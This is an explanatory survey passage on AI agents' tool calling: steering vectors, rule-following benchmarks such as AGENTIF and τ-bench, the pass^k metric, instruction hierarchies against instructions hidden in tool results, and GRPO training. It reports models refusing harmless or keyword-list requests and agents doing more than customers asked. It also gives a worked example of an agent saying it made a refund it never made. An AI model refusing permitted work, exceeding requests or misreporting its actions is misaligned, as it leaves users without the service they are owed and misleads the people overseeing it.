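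The researchers had chosen the original pairs for their clear contrast, so real conversations are a better test. For each of seven models with 4 to 24 billion weights, they took up to 200 points in τ²-bench conversations where the model would have called a tool, and 200 where it would have replied in text. For Qwen3-8B, the context at these points was 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and contained 16 to 43 tools.

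| Model | Calls suppressed | Text replies turned into calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random vectors never turned a text reply into a call, and they suppressed no more than 8% of calls except in Qwen3.5-9B, where they suppressed 17.3%. So the direction does influence calling in realistic conversations, but it does not reliably control it. Qwen3-8B still made nearly two thirds of its calls after the direction was removed. In Qwen3.5-4B, the vector turned only 7.5% of text replies into calls, even though the researchers had built it from the same kind of τ²-bench conversation.

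### A tendency to call and requests that suppress it

Gong and colleagues found that the rest of the prompt already made a call likely without the verb "write", and that verbs such as "discuss" suppressed it. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the average probability of a call in Qwen3-8B. The neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" or "consider". The format template is the passage that tells the model how to write a call.

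| Prompt contains | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema and format template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| No tool schema | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| No format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The drop without the template is partly unsurprising, since nothing then tells the model to use that format. In the last row, with only the template, Qwen3-8B almost always started a call, even when asked to discuss something and given no tool to call. Adding the schema made the model more sensitive to the request, although other text of the same length had some of this effect. A task was also necessary, since the model made no calls with the full prompt when the user's turn was empty or contained an unrelated question.

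To see how analysis verbs suppress calls, the researchers used transcoders, which approximate the output of part of a layer as a sum of many features. Between layers 20 and 23, features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features that were more active on action prompts, and they mostly pushed against calling. Switching off five of these features, out of 655,360, raised the share of calls on analysis prompts to 25.5%, so these five help suppress calls, but most of the suppression comes from elsewhere. In all seven models, the features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed more, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.3.

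None of this shows whether the model decides well. Gong and colleagues looked only at the token that opens a call and did not check whether the calls they induced used the right tool or completed the task. For a model that reasons first, the decision may also depend on its reasoning trace.

A separate benchmark, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that vectors of this kind are not yet a practical way to control agents. It tests whether models call a suitable tool, ask for missing information or abstain. On Qwen3-8B, one method of adding vectors got the first decision right 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for an ordinary prompt. But it succeeded in only 16.25% of the follow-up turns, compared with 24.5% for the prompt.

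### One vector for each tool

The tool-call vector concerns whether to call, and Wu and colleagues studied which tool a model chooses. They put the opening of a call into the prompt so that the next thing the model wrote was the tool's name. For each tool, they took two or three requests that need it and averaged the model's internal vectors at the last token of the prompt. The result is a tool vector:

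$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i^{(j)}$$

To predict which tool a new request needs, they picked the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to the request's own internal vector. To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

They tested eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion weights on a list of 15 invented tools, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and the change applied at the last layer. The list gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of tools. With the change, the models named the target tool for 56% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model. Without it, they named the target in at most 1% of cases. Most targets were wrong for the request, so the test measures how well the change controls which tool a model names, not how well the model chooses.

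Many of the failures occur because some tool names begin the same way. A change at the last layer affects only the next token, and four of the tools began with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. A model pushed from get_weather toward get_news still writes "get" and then completes the name as get_weather. This rules out the 12 pairs in which both tools begin with "get". From each of the other 11 tools, the change can reach only one of the four "get" tools, which rules out another 33 pairs. The models switched tools in 72% to 99% of the remaining 165 pairs.

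Real tools often share prefixes too. On the ToolBench list of 15 real APIs, the change produced the exact target in only 23% to 37% of trials, although it usually produced an API from the right group. In recorded τ-bench conversations, it switched 31% to 43% of calls in the three models tested. With 150 tools, the same three models produced the full name for only 20% to 25% of pairs.

The switching at the last layer also has a simpler explanation, that the vector just raises the score of the target name's first token. Writing that token directly into the output worked even better. In the middle layers of three models, however, the tool vectors switched more calls than vectors built only to raise that score. At the layers where this advantage was largest, the vectors seem to affect the choice itself, because 92% to 100% of the switches remained after the researchers removed the part of the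 vector that raises the name's score.

Predicting the needed tool from a model's internal vectors is weaker evidence of a decision, because the prediction may only reflect the topic of the request. A text encoder that read only the request identified the right tool about as well as the internal vectors did. The shuffled MetaTool lists allow a stricter test, since the request stays the same while the model's answer changes. In Gemma 3 4B, the internal vector matched the model's answer for that list order in 172 trials and its answer for the other order in 75. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, too close to pass the test the researchers had set in advance. Only Gemma's vector at that position clearly contained more than the meaning of the request.

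The tool vectors did not give control over arguments, and attempts to set an argument's value failed. After a switch, some models filled in arguments that suited the new tool, but they did much the same when the researchers wrote the new tool's name for them. On 20 airline tasks, replacing the model's chosen tool with the one predicted from the tool vectors changed success by between −30 and +5 points across five models, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

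### What training adds

Wu and colleagues also compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models on BFCL. The table shows how often each model wrote the right tool's name and how often the nearest tool vector was the right tool's. The base models answered 300 requests and the tuned models 200.

| Model | Base: wrote the name | Base: nearest vector | Tuned: wrote the name | Tuned: nearest vector |
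|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3% | 75% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 61% | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 82% | 90% | 53% |

The base models almost never wrote the right name, but their internal vectors distinguished requests for different tools. Vectors from the base version of Gemma 3 4B also worked on the tuned version and vice versa, keeping 78% to 93% of their accuracy in the middle layers. This suggests that post-training mostly teaches a model to act on distinctions it can already represent. But the text encoder found the right tool for 81% of requests without any language model choosing among tools, so the base models may have represented only what each request was about and still needed to learn to connect that to a tool.

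Part of the gap comes from format. The base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote the right tool name for 58% of BFCL requests, and for 80% when the prompt already contained the opening of the answer. When given an opening, Llama's base version chose correctly on 63% of MetaTool requests, not far below the tuned version's 75%. The opening didn't help the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which stayed below 3% on BFCL. Training therefore seems mainly to teach Qwen and Llama to answer in the right format, and to teach Gemma something more. The comparison can't show which stage of training is responsible, because the tuned models had gone through all of them.

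## Following long sets of rules through a conversation (2024 to 2026)

An agent can choose the right tool and fill in its arguments correctly but still break the operator's rules. In real agents, these rules often fill several pages of the system prompt.

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 found on GitHub, including the prompt of the coding tool Cursor, and 10 from agents in industrial use. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them to be more realistic. Removing near-duplicates left 707 combinations of a system prompt and a request. These average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules, compared with fewer than 50 words and one or two rules in IFEval. The longest has 15,630 words.

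The rules cover format, content, style, and tool use, such as which tools the model may call and what type each argument must have. Many rules apply only under certain conditions. Code checks the simplest rules, GPT-4o judges those that require understanding, and some checks use both.

None of the 15 models tested did well. The table shows how often four of them followed each kind of rule, and in how many prompts they followed every rule.

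| Model | Plainly stated rules | Conditional rules | Tool rules | All rules | Prompts with every rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 43.2% | 59.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 43.2% | 58.5% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 40.8% | 56.7% | 21.9% |

GPT-4o had scored 87.0% on IFEval. The models did worst on conditional rules. Most of the shop's refund policy is conditional, since whether the assistant may issue a refund depends on the delivery date and the customer's answer. All of these models are now old, so the scores are better evidence of which rules are hard than of what current agents can do.

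### How failures on single rules add up

Small error rates add up over many rules, as they do over many steps. If failures were independent, a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 12 rules in only 54% of prompts. By the same calculation, o1-mini, which followed individual rules 59.8% of the time, would follow all 12 in 0.2% of prompts, but it followed every rule in 26.9% of them.

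The way Qi and colleagues compute the two scores probably explains much of this gap. If prompt $i$ has $C_i$ rules that apply and the model follows $s_i$ of them, the scores over $N$ prompts are

$$\text{rule score} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i C_i} \qquad \text{prompt score} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } s_i = C_i}{N}$$

Suppose a model follows all 4 rules in one prompt and 10 of the 20 rules in another. Its rule score, the share of rules it followed, is 14/24, or 58%, but its prompt score, the share of prompts in which it followed every rule, is 50%. Long prompts lower the rule score because they contribute most of the rules, while short prompts are easier to get completely right. Failures may also cluster, since a response in the wrong format can break several rules at once.

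The simple calculation works better when researchers choose rules that don't depend on each other. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested 14 models on writing a text under 1 to 12 rules, all checked with code. The average correlation between failures on two rules was 0.017, where 0 means no connection. Performance fell exponentially as the number of rules grew, then levelled off at about 16%, and models stopped being reliable beyond five or six rules. Adding rules hurt performance 2.4 times as much on rules about how parts of a text relate to each other as on rules about individual words, although the first kind were not harder on their own.

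### From 500 keywords to thousands

Other researchers have used far more rules, but much simpler ones. In IFScale, a benchmark from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025), models must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, such as "customer" and "revenue". Each word counts as one instruction, and a program checks for an exact match. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

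According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), some reasoning models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. With 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end of the list much more often than words near the start, and with 500 they missed words throughout.

These limits have since risen a great deal. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun of the original study by Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring agents. Three models from the original study scored about the same as before, which suggests the results are comparable. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000.

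| Model | What happened with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of 5,000 words, and often refused when a list contained words associated with danger |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often used up its output limit on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, and sometimes stopped partway with an apology |

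Arize ran only a few tests at each length and removed dangerous-sounding words to reduce Claude's refusals, so the limits it found are approximate. But the improvement from a few hundred words to thousands is too large for these problems to explain.

A limit of 5,000 and a limit of five or six can both be right because the tests measure different things. Arize reports the share of required words that a model included. A report with 99% of 5,000 words still lacks 50 of them and would fail a test that requires every one. Kutomanov describes a study by Eliav that counted only answers that broke no rules. With 80 rules, almost no answers from any of the study's five models passed, regardless of how the researchers formatted the rules or where they put them.

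Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini could follow only a limited number of rules, even when each rule simply replaced one word with another. The test text had no meaning, so the rules could not interfere with each other. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The study tested only this model, which dates from 2024.

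Keyword lists are a useful test of whether a model loses track of items in a long prompt. A model that fails this test is unlikely to follow an equally long policy, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model will follow one. A model can satisfy a keyword rule with one word anywhere in its report, whereas a policy rule may depend on a date in a tool result, make an exception to another rule, or matter only on the tenth turn. Arize calls its result evidence that long instruction files are workable, not proof that models follow every kind of instruction in them.

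### Rules that last through a conversation

Rules in a system prompt apply throughout a conversation. According to Kutomanov's review of earlier work, a 2026 benchmark called SEQUOR tested models on rules that applied over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several.

Models fail to follow rules partly because the rules end up far back in the context. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with up to six rules spread over 20 turns, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. A harness can do this automatically, though the repeated rules use tokens on every pass.

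Scores also depend on the scoring method. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which a language model judged that 65.7% of responses followed all ten instructions, while a program found that only 21.3% did. This is a reason to be cautious about any score that relies on a judge model, including part of the scores by Qi and colleagues. Tests that score actions by checking a database avoid this problem.

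### A customer, a policy and a database

Yao and colleagues built the customer-service test τ-bench around such a database check. Its setting resembles the refund example. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that describe who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. The agent learns this only through the conversation.

One airline task shows how the rules interact. A customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. Her ticket is in basic economy, and the policy forbids changes to such tickets. But it allows customers to cancel them within 24 hours of booking, and she booked 21 hours ago. According to her instructions, she wants to cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. The agent therefore has to refuse the change, check the time of booking, cancel the ticket and book a new one.

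An agent fails the final database check if it changes the ticket directly or refuses to do anything. It also fails if it does everything right and then makes an extra change the customer didn't request.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks, including 12% for critical errors. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks also have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictions with the policy. Small differences between high scores on the original tasks therefore mean little.

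### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A shop needs its assistant to handle a request correctly every time, but models choose tokens at random and can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent completes a task in all of $k$ independent attempts. If an agent completes a task $c$ times in $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is

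$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. The benchmark's score is the average of this fraction over all tasks.

Suppose the assistant handles the kettle refund correctly in 6 of 8 attempts. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and in 15 of them all four attempts are successful, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average because it allows the same successful attempt to count more than once.

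Programming benchmarks often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In this example pass@4 is 100%, since only two attempts failed and any four must include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the best, but not a shop, where a correct refund on the fourth attempt doesn't undo three wrong ones.

Comparing pass^1 with pass^4 also shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^1 of 50% and a pass^4 of 50%. If it instead completes every task half the time, its pass^1 is still 50% but its pass^4 is about 6%. The operator can send the hard requests to a person in the first case, but not in the second, where any request may fail.

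In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed well over half of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 on those tasks was below 25%.

Repeating the same request doesn't show whether an agent fails when customers word it differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, made ten variants of each IFEval prompt by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra instruction, or changing a detail such as the number of words. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, scored 95.9% on the original prompts but passed all ten variants for only about 78% of them. An operator who tests an agent with one wording per task will therefore overestimate how well it handles real requests.

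### Scores on τ-bench and its successors

Barres and colleagues at the customer-service company Sierra added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. If mobile data stops working, the agent can switch on roaming in the telecom company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The agent has to explain what to do and interpret what the customer reports. Agents scored around 20 points lower than when they controlled all the tools themselves, so guiding another person accounted for much of the difficulty.

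*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) added a bank whose policy doesn't fit in a short prompt. The rules are spread over 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The documents also describe 51 tools that the agent can't use until it finds them there. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

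The table compares the best early scores with later ones. All are for a single attempt.

| Tasks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 72.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Above 80% for leading models |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 98.2% (GLM-5) |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |

The early retail score comes from Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* and the later one from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The online magazine Aigazine reports the telecom score from an Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and the latest banking score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The tests did not all use the same settings. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* explains that Sierra corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in 2026, so part of the improvement on these tasks may come from better answer keys.

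Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty in the banking tasks. When Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents directly into the context, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, rose only to 39.7%. The models still had to combine rules from different documents and apply them in the right order.

GPT-5.5 shows that following a long keyword list is different from following a policy. It could include 99% of a list of 5,000 keywords in a report, but it completed 37.4% of the banking tasks in Sierra's tests. Its pass^4 was 20.6%. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, its pass^4 would have been 2%, so it must complete some tasks quite reliably and fail most others.

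Sierra read thousands of records of these conversations and found that weaker models often searched once, at the start, and then relied on what they had found. Stronger models searched again when the customer mentioned something new. GPT-5.5 did so with fewer, more precise searches, 9.1 per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Another common failure was doing more than the customer asked. For example, a model might order a replacement card as requested but also open a fraud dispute.

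Speech makes these tasks harder. Sierra reports that text agents with reasoning completed about 85% of the tasks in its voice benchmark, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% in realistic conditions with noise and interruptions. A single misheard letter in a name or email address can prevent the agent from identifying the customer, and every later step fails. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI developer can build a customer-service agent. In some of its 53 tasks, the developer has to interview a simulated client to learn the requirements or discover faults in the client's software.

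### Clarification and follow-up requests

A τ-bench customer begins with a fixed goal, but real customers often leave out details and ask for something else once they have an answer. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests both situations with 2,620 problems and 1,827 tools. Each conversation starts with a vague request, such as asking when a "big game" will take place. The agent has to ask which sport, team and month the user means before it can look up the answer. A simulated user then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation.

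The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 69.6% of all requests. If its successes had been independent, it would have fulfilled all three requests in 34% of conversations, but it did so in 39.8%. The actual rate is probably higher because some problems are easier throughout, or because an agent that finds the right tool early may keep benefiting from it.

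All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, but this doesn't prove that they lose track of the conversation. The language model that judged success saw only the tool results for the current request. If an agent correctly reused a fact from an earlier result, the judge could conclude that the agent had made it up. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much this lowered the follow-up scores. GPT-OSS-120B also ended many conversations in the wrong format, which accounts for part of its drop.

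A model can conduct a conversation well without fulfilling the user's request. GPT-5.4 mini got the highest overall score for dialogue quality, which covers qualities such as consistency and efficiency, but ranked second to last in fulfilling requests. It made the fewest tool calls of any model, which helped its efficiency score whether or not the user got a useful answer. Operators who review only how their agent's conversations read could therefore choose the wrong model.

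### Whose instructions count

An agent's context contains the operator's system prompt, the customer's messages and text returned by tools, which anyone may have written. When these conflict, the model needs a way to determine which to follow.

The usual ranking puts the operator's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools. This order matters only when instructions conflict. If the customer asks for a reply in Spanish and the policy doesn't mention language, the assistant should write in Spanish. If she asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 60 days ago, the assistant should follow the policy. If an order record contains the note "Leave with a neighbour", the assistant should treat it as information about the delivery, not as a request.

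A model can learn this ranking because the chat template marks the source of each message with special tokens. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they trained GPT-3.5 to use it. They made two kinds of examples:

- In the first, the instructions are compatible. The researchers split a request into parts, put these in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request.
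- In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The model learned to respond as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent.

The trained model followed higher-ranked instructions more reliably, even in some kinds of conflict that its training didn't include, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests. For tool results, the researchers used a simpler rule, which was to ignore every instruction in them.

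That rule is too simple for the bank in τ-Knowledge, where the agent finds the bank's policies by searching documents, so the rules it has to obey arrive as tool results. The agent would fail these tasks if it ignored every instruction in a tool result, but obeying them all would be unsafe when documents come from strangers. A text's rank therefore has to depend on who wrote it and what the operator has authorised. The operator can help by stating in the system prompt which collections of documents contain binding rules.

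Rules within a single system prompt can also conflict. Qi and colleagues found that some rules govern other rules, for example by setting which one takes priority, and identified these as a separate source of failure.

The τ-bench tasks test part of this ranking, since customers often ask for things that the policy forbids. But high scores are weak evidence of how a model handles instructions in tool results, because the databases in those tasks contain ordinary records. Training makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the shop's own code still needs to check actions such as payments.

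### When training on tasks weakens the rules

Training on maths problems made some models worse at following instructions, and rewarding agents only for completing tasks can have the same effect. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem in two coding models. System prompts for coding agents include rules such as which tools the agent may use and how to format its output. Poolside found that models tended to stop following these rules during reinforcement learning unless explicitly trained on them. In more than half of the tasks, the model got no reward because it broke a rule in the system prompt before any of its code was evaluated.

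Poolside addressed this problem by adding rules to its supervised fine-tuning examples, before reinforcement learning began. A language model wrote several sets of extra requirements for each programming task, and Poolside added these to the system prompt. It then generated trajectories that solved the task and followed the requirements. To measure progress, it added rules to a standard programming benchmark in the same way and recorded how often the model solved the problem and how often it followed the rules. A judge model split each system prompt into separate requirements and checked whether each was met.

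Training on these examples improved rule-following, and the models also solved more of the programming problems. Poolside doesn't report the size of either effect, so it is hard to say how much of the forgetting the training prevented. The rewards it lists for reinforcement learning cover completed tasks, malformed calls, tool errors and giving up too early, but not obedience to the system prompt.

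Other researchers have rewarded rule-following directly. According to Kutomanov, one team developed AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 conversations written by experts, and rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting every criterion in a list. This raised the model's score by 6.7 points. The criteria included requirements in the system prompt and those that users had set in earlier turns.

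## Reinforcement learning joins reasoning to tool use (2024 to 2026)

A chain-of-thought prompt only shows a model what reasoning looks like, but reinforcement learning can teach it which reasoning works by making the text that led to a correct answer more likely. From late 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train reasoning, and soon afterwards to train reasoning and tool use together.

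### From prompted to trained reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024. It writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for US high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

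OpenAI did not publish its training method. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described one that worked, and the company released the model's weights. In the main experiment, DeepSeek trained a base model on problems whose answers a program can check, without examples of reasoning to imitate. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The model's reasoning traces also grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. The traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final version of R1 on some readable examples before reinforcement learning.

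At release, neither o1 nor R1 could call tools while reasoning. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could search the web or run a program in the middle of its reasoning, read the result and continue. Lambert describes this as ReAct's idea scaled up with reinforcement learning. In ReAct, people wrote the example thoughts, whereas a model trained like o3 learns from its own successes and failures when to call a tool.

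Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, about a search agent, argues for training agents with reinforcement learning instead of on demonstrations because the model learns planning and tool use together from whole trajectories. It adds that demonstrations are tied to particular tool versions, so a model that imitates them adapts badly when the tools change.

### One training step

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. One step works as follows:

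1. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. A program checks the outcome of each attempt $i$ and gives it a reward $r_i$.
3. The training software compares each reward with those of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

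$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the shop's assistant handles the broken kettle four times with a simulated customer, and the reward is 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise. If two of the four attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Attempt | What the assistant did | Reward | Advantage |
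|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order, asked for consent, refunded the kettle | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Looked up the order, refunded the kettle without asking | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Looked up the order, asked for consent, refunded the mug | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Told the customer that it had refunded her, but made no call | 0 | −1 |

Attempt 2 broke rule 4 of the refund policy, but the database check can't detect this, so training makes such refunds more likely. If the shop also checks for consent, only attempt 1 earns a reward. The mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so attempt 1 has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. A successful attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in the group succeed.

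The training software then changes the weights to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t} m_{i,t} \, \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens from tools or the customer, as in the loss mask for supervised fine-tuning, and $M$ is the number of tokens the model wrote. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% does not improve the objective further, which discourages large changes based on a few attempts. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt separately and adds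 a penalty for drifting from an earlier model, much as InstructGPT's training did.

Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so in attempt 3 the correct lookup becomes less likely along with the mistaken refund. Successful attempts also contain the lookup and can correct this. But an agent's trajectory can have 100,000 to a million tokens, according to Lambert, and a single reward at the end gives very little information about each of them.

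A group of attempts also teaches the model nothing if all of them succeed or all fail, because every reward then equals the group's mean. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to work in a command-line terminal and found that about 40% of groups contained no successful attempts. Its software discards groups with identical rewards and samples more tasks until it has a full batch.

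### Training with and without tools

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without a tool by training two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on maths problems. One version could only reason in text, while the other could also write Python code during its reasoning and read the output. The version with Python solved 67.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after 400 training steps, compared with 40.0% after 1,080 steps for the text-only version.

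The two versions differ in their training as well as in the tool. The researchers had fine-tuned the Python version on examples of reasoning with code, which brought it to 40.9% before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added about 26 points.

A tool does little for a model that doesn't know how to use it. Ivison and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 9B on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It scored 67.5% without tools and 72.2% with a terminal, a difference within the margin of error. After reinforcement learning on their terminal tasks, it scored 93.3% with the terminal. The researchers noticed that it had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems, which the original model did not do. The training may also have improved its general reasoning, but the comparison can't separate the two effects because it doesn't include a score for the trained model without the terminal.

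### Reasoning between tool calls

How much a model should reason before a call depends on how much the call has to accomplish. GPT-4o mini's maths score collapsed when Fan made it answer through a function call with no text before it, because the call contained the final answer and all the reasoning had to come first. A call such as get_order needs much less reasoning beforehand, since the model only has to copy an order number and can reason further once it has the result.

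Developers must also decide how long to keep the reasoning. Lambert notes that most systems keep it between the tool calls of one turn, then delete it when the user writes again, to save money. Ivison and colleagues edited their models' chat template so that reasoning from earlier steps stayed in the context. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to work with its whole reasoning history across turns, which has made the model dependent on that history. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that output quality may become very unstable if a harness fails to return the earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 from another model mid-session.

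Reinforcement learning can also shorten a model's reasoning. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter article on K3's technical report, Moonshot sets a token budget for each problem and gives a reward of −1 to attempts that exceed it. Training starts with the largest budget and gradually lowers it, which produces versions of the model that reason less.

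### Building the environments

Reinforcement learning on maths problems needs only questions and answers. Training an agent also requires an environment, which consists of somewhere to act, such as a computer with files and running services, and a program that checks the result. Lambert calls environments the bottleneck for training agents, because developers need thousands of them and can easily make tasks that are trivial or far too hard.

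Ivison and colleagues produced 13,565 environments for terminal tasks:

1. Software picks a combination of features for each task, including the field, the skills required, the type of user and the difficulty, which ranges from a few commands to 30 to 60.
2. Gemini 3 Pro writes the instructions, the files, the tests and the recipe for building the computer. Some tasks include an image or a recording, which the text-only model has to examine with command-line tools.
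3. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews each task and repairs it if necessary. The researchers drop tasks that it can't repair.

The third stage, which repaired flawed tasks, was important. In the original data, 76.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% gave away the answer in the agent's starting files. Training on the unrepaired tasks raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 49.4% to 59.8%, while training on the repaired tasks raised it to 65.6%.

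The reward depended only on the outcome. Each training step used eight tasks, with 32 attempts per task and up to 64 tool calls per attempt. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench Lite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 before and after training.

| Model | Lite: before | Lite: after | 2.1: before | 2.1: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 7.1% | 18.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 33.6% | 54.3% | 15.5% | 24.6% |
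| Qwen 3.5 9B | 49.4% | 65.6% | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 74.2% | 77.4% | 43.6% | 43.9% |

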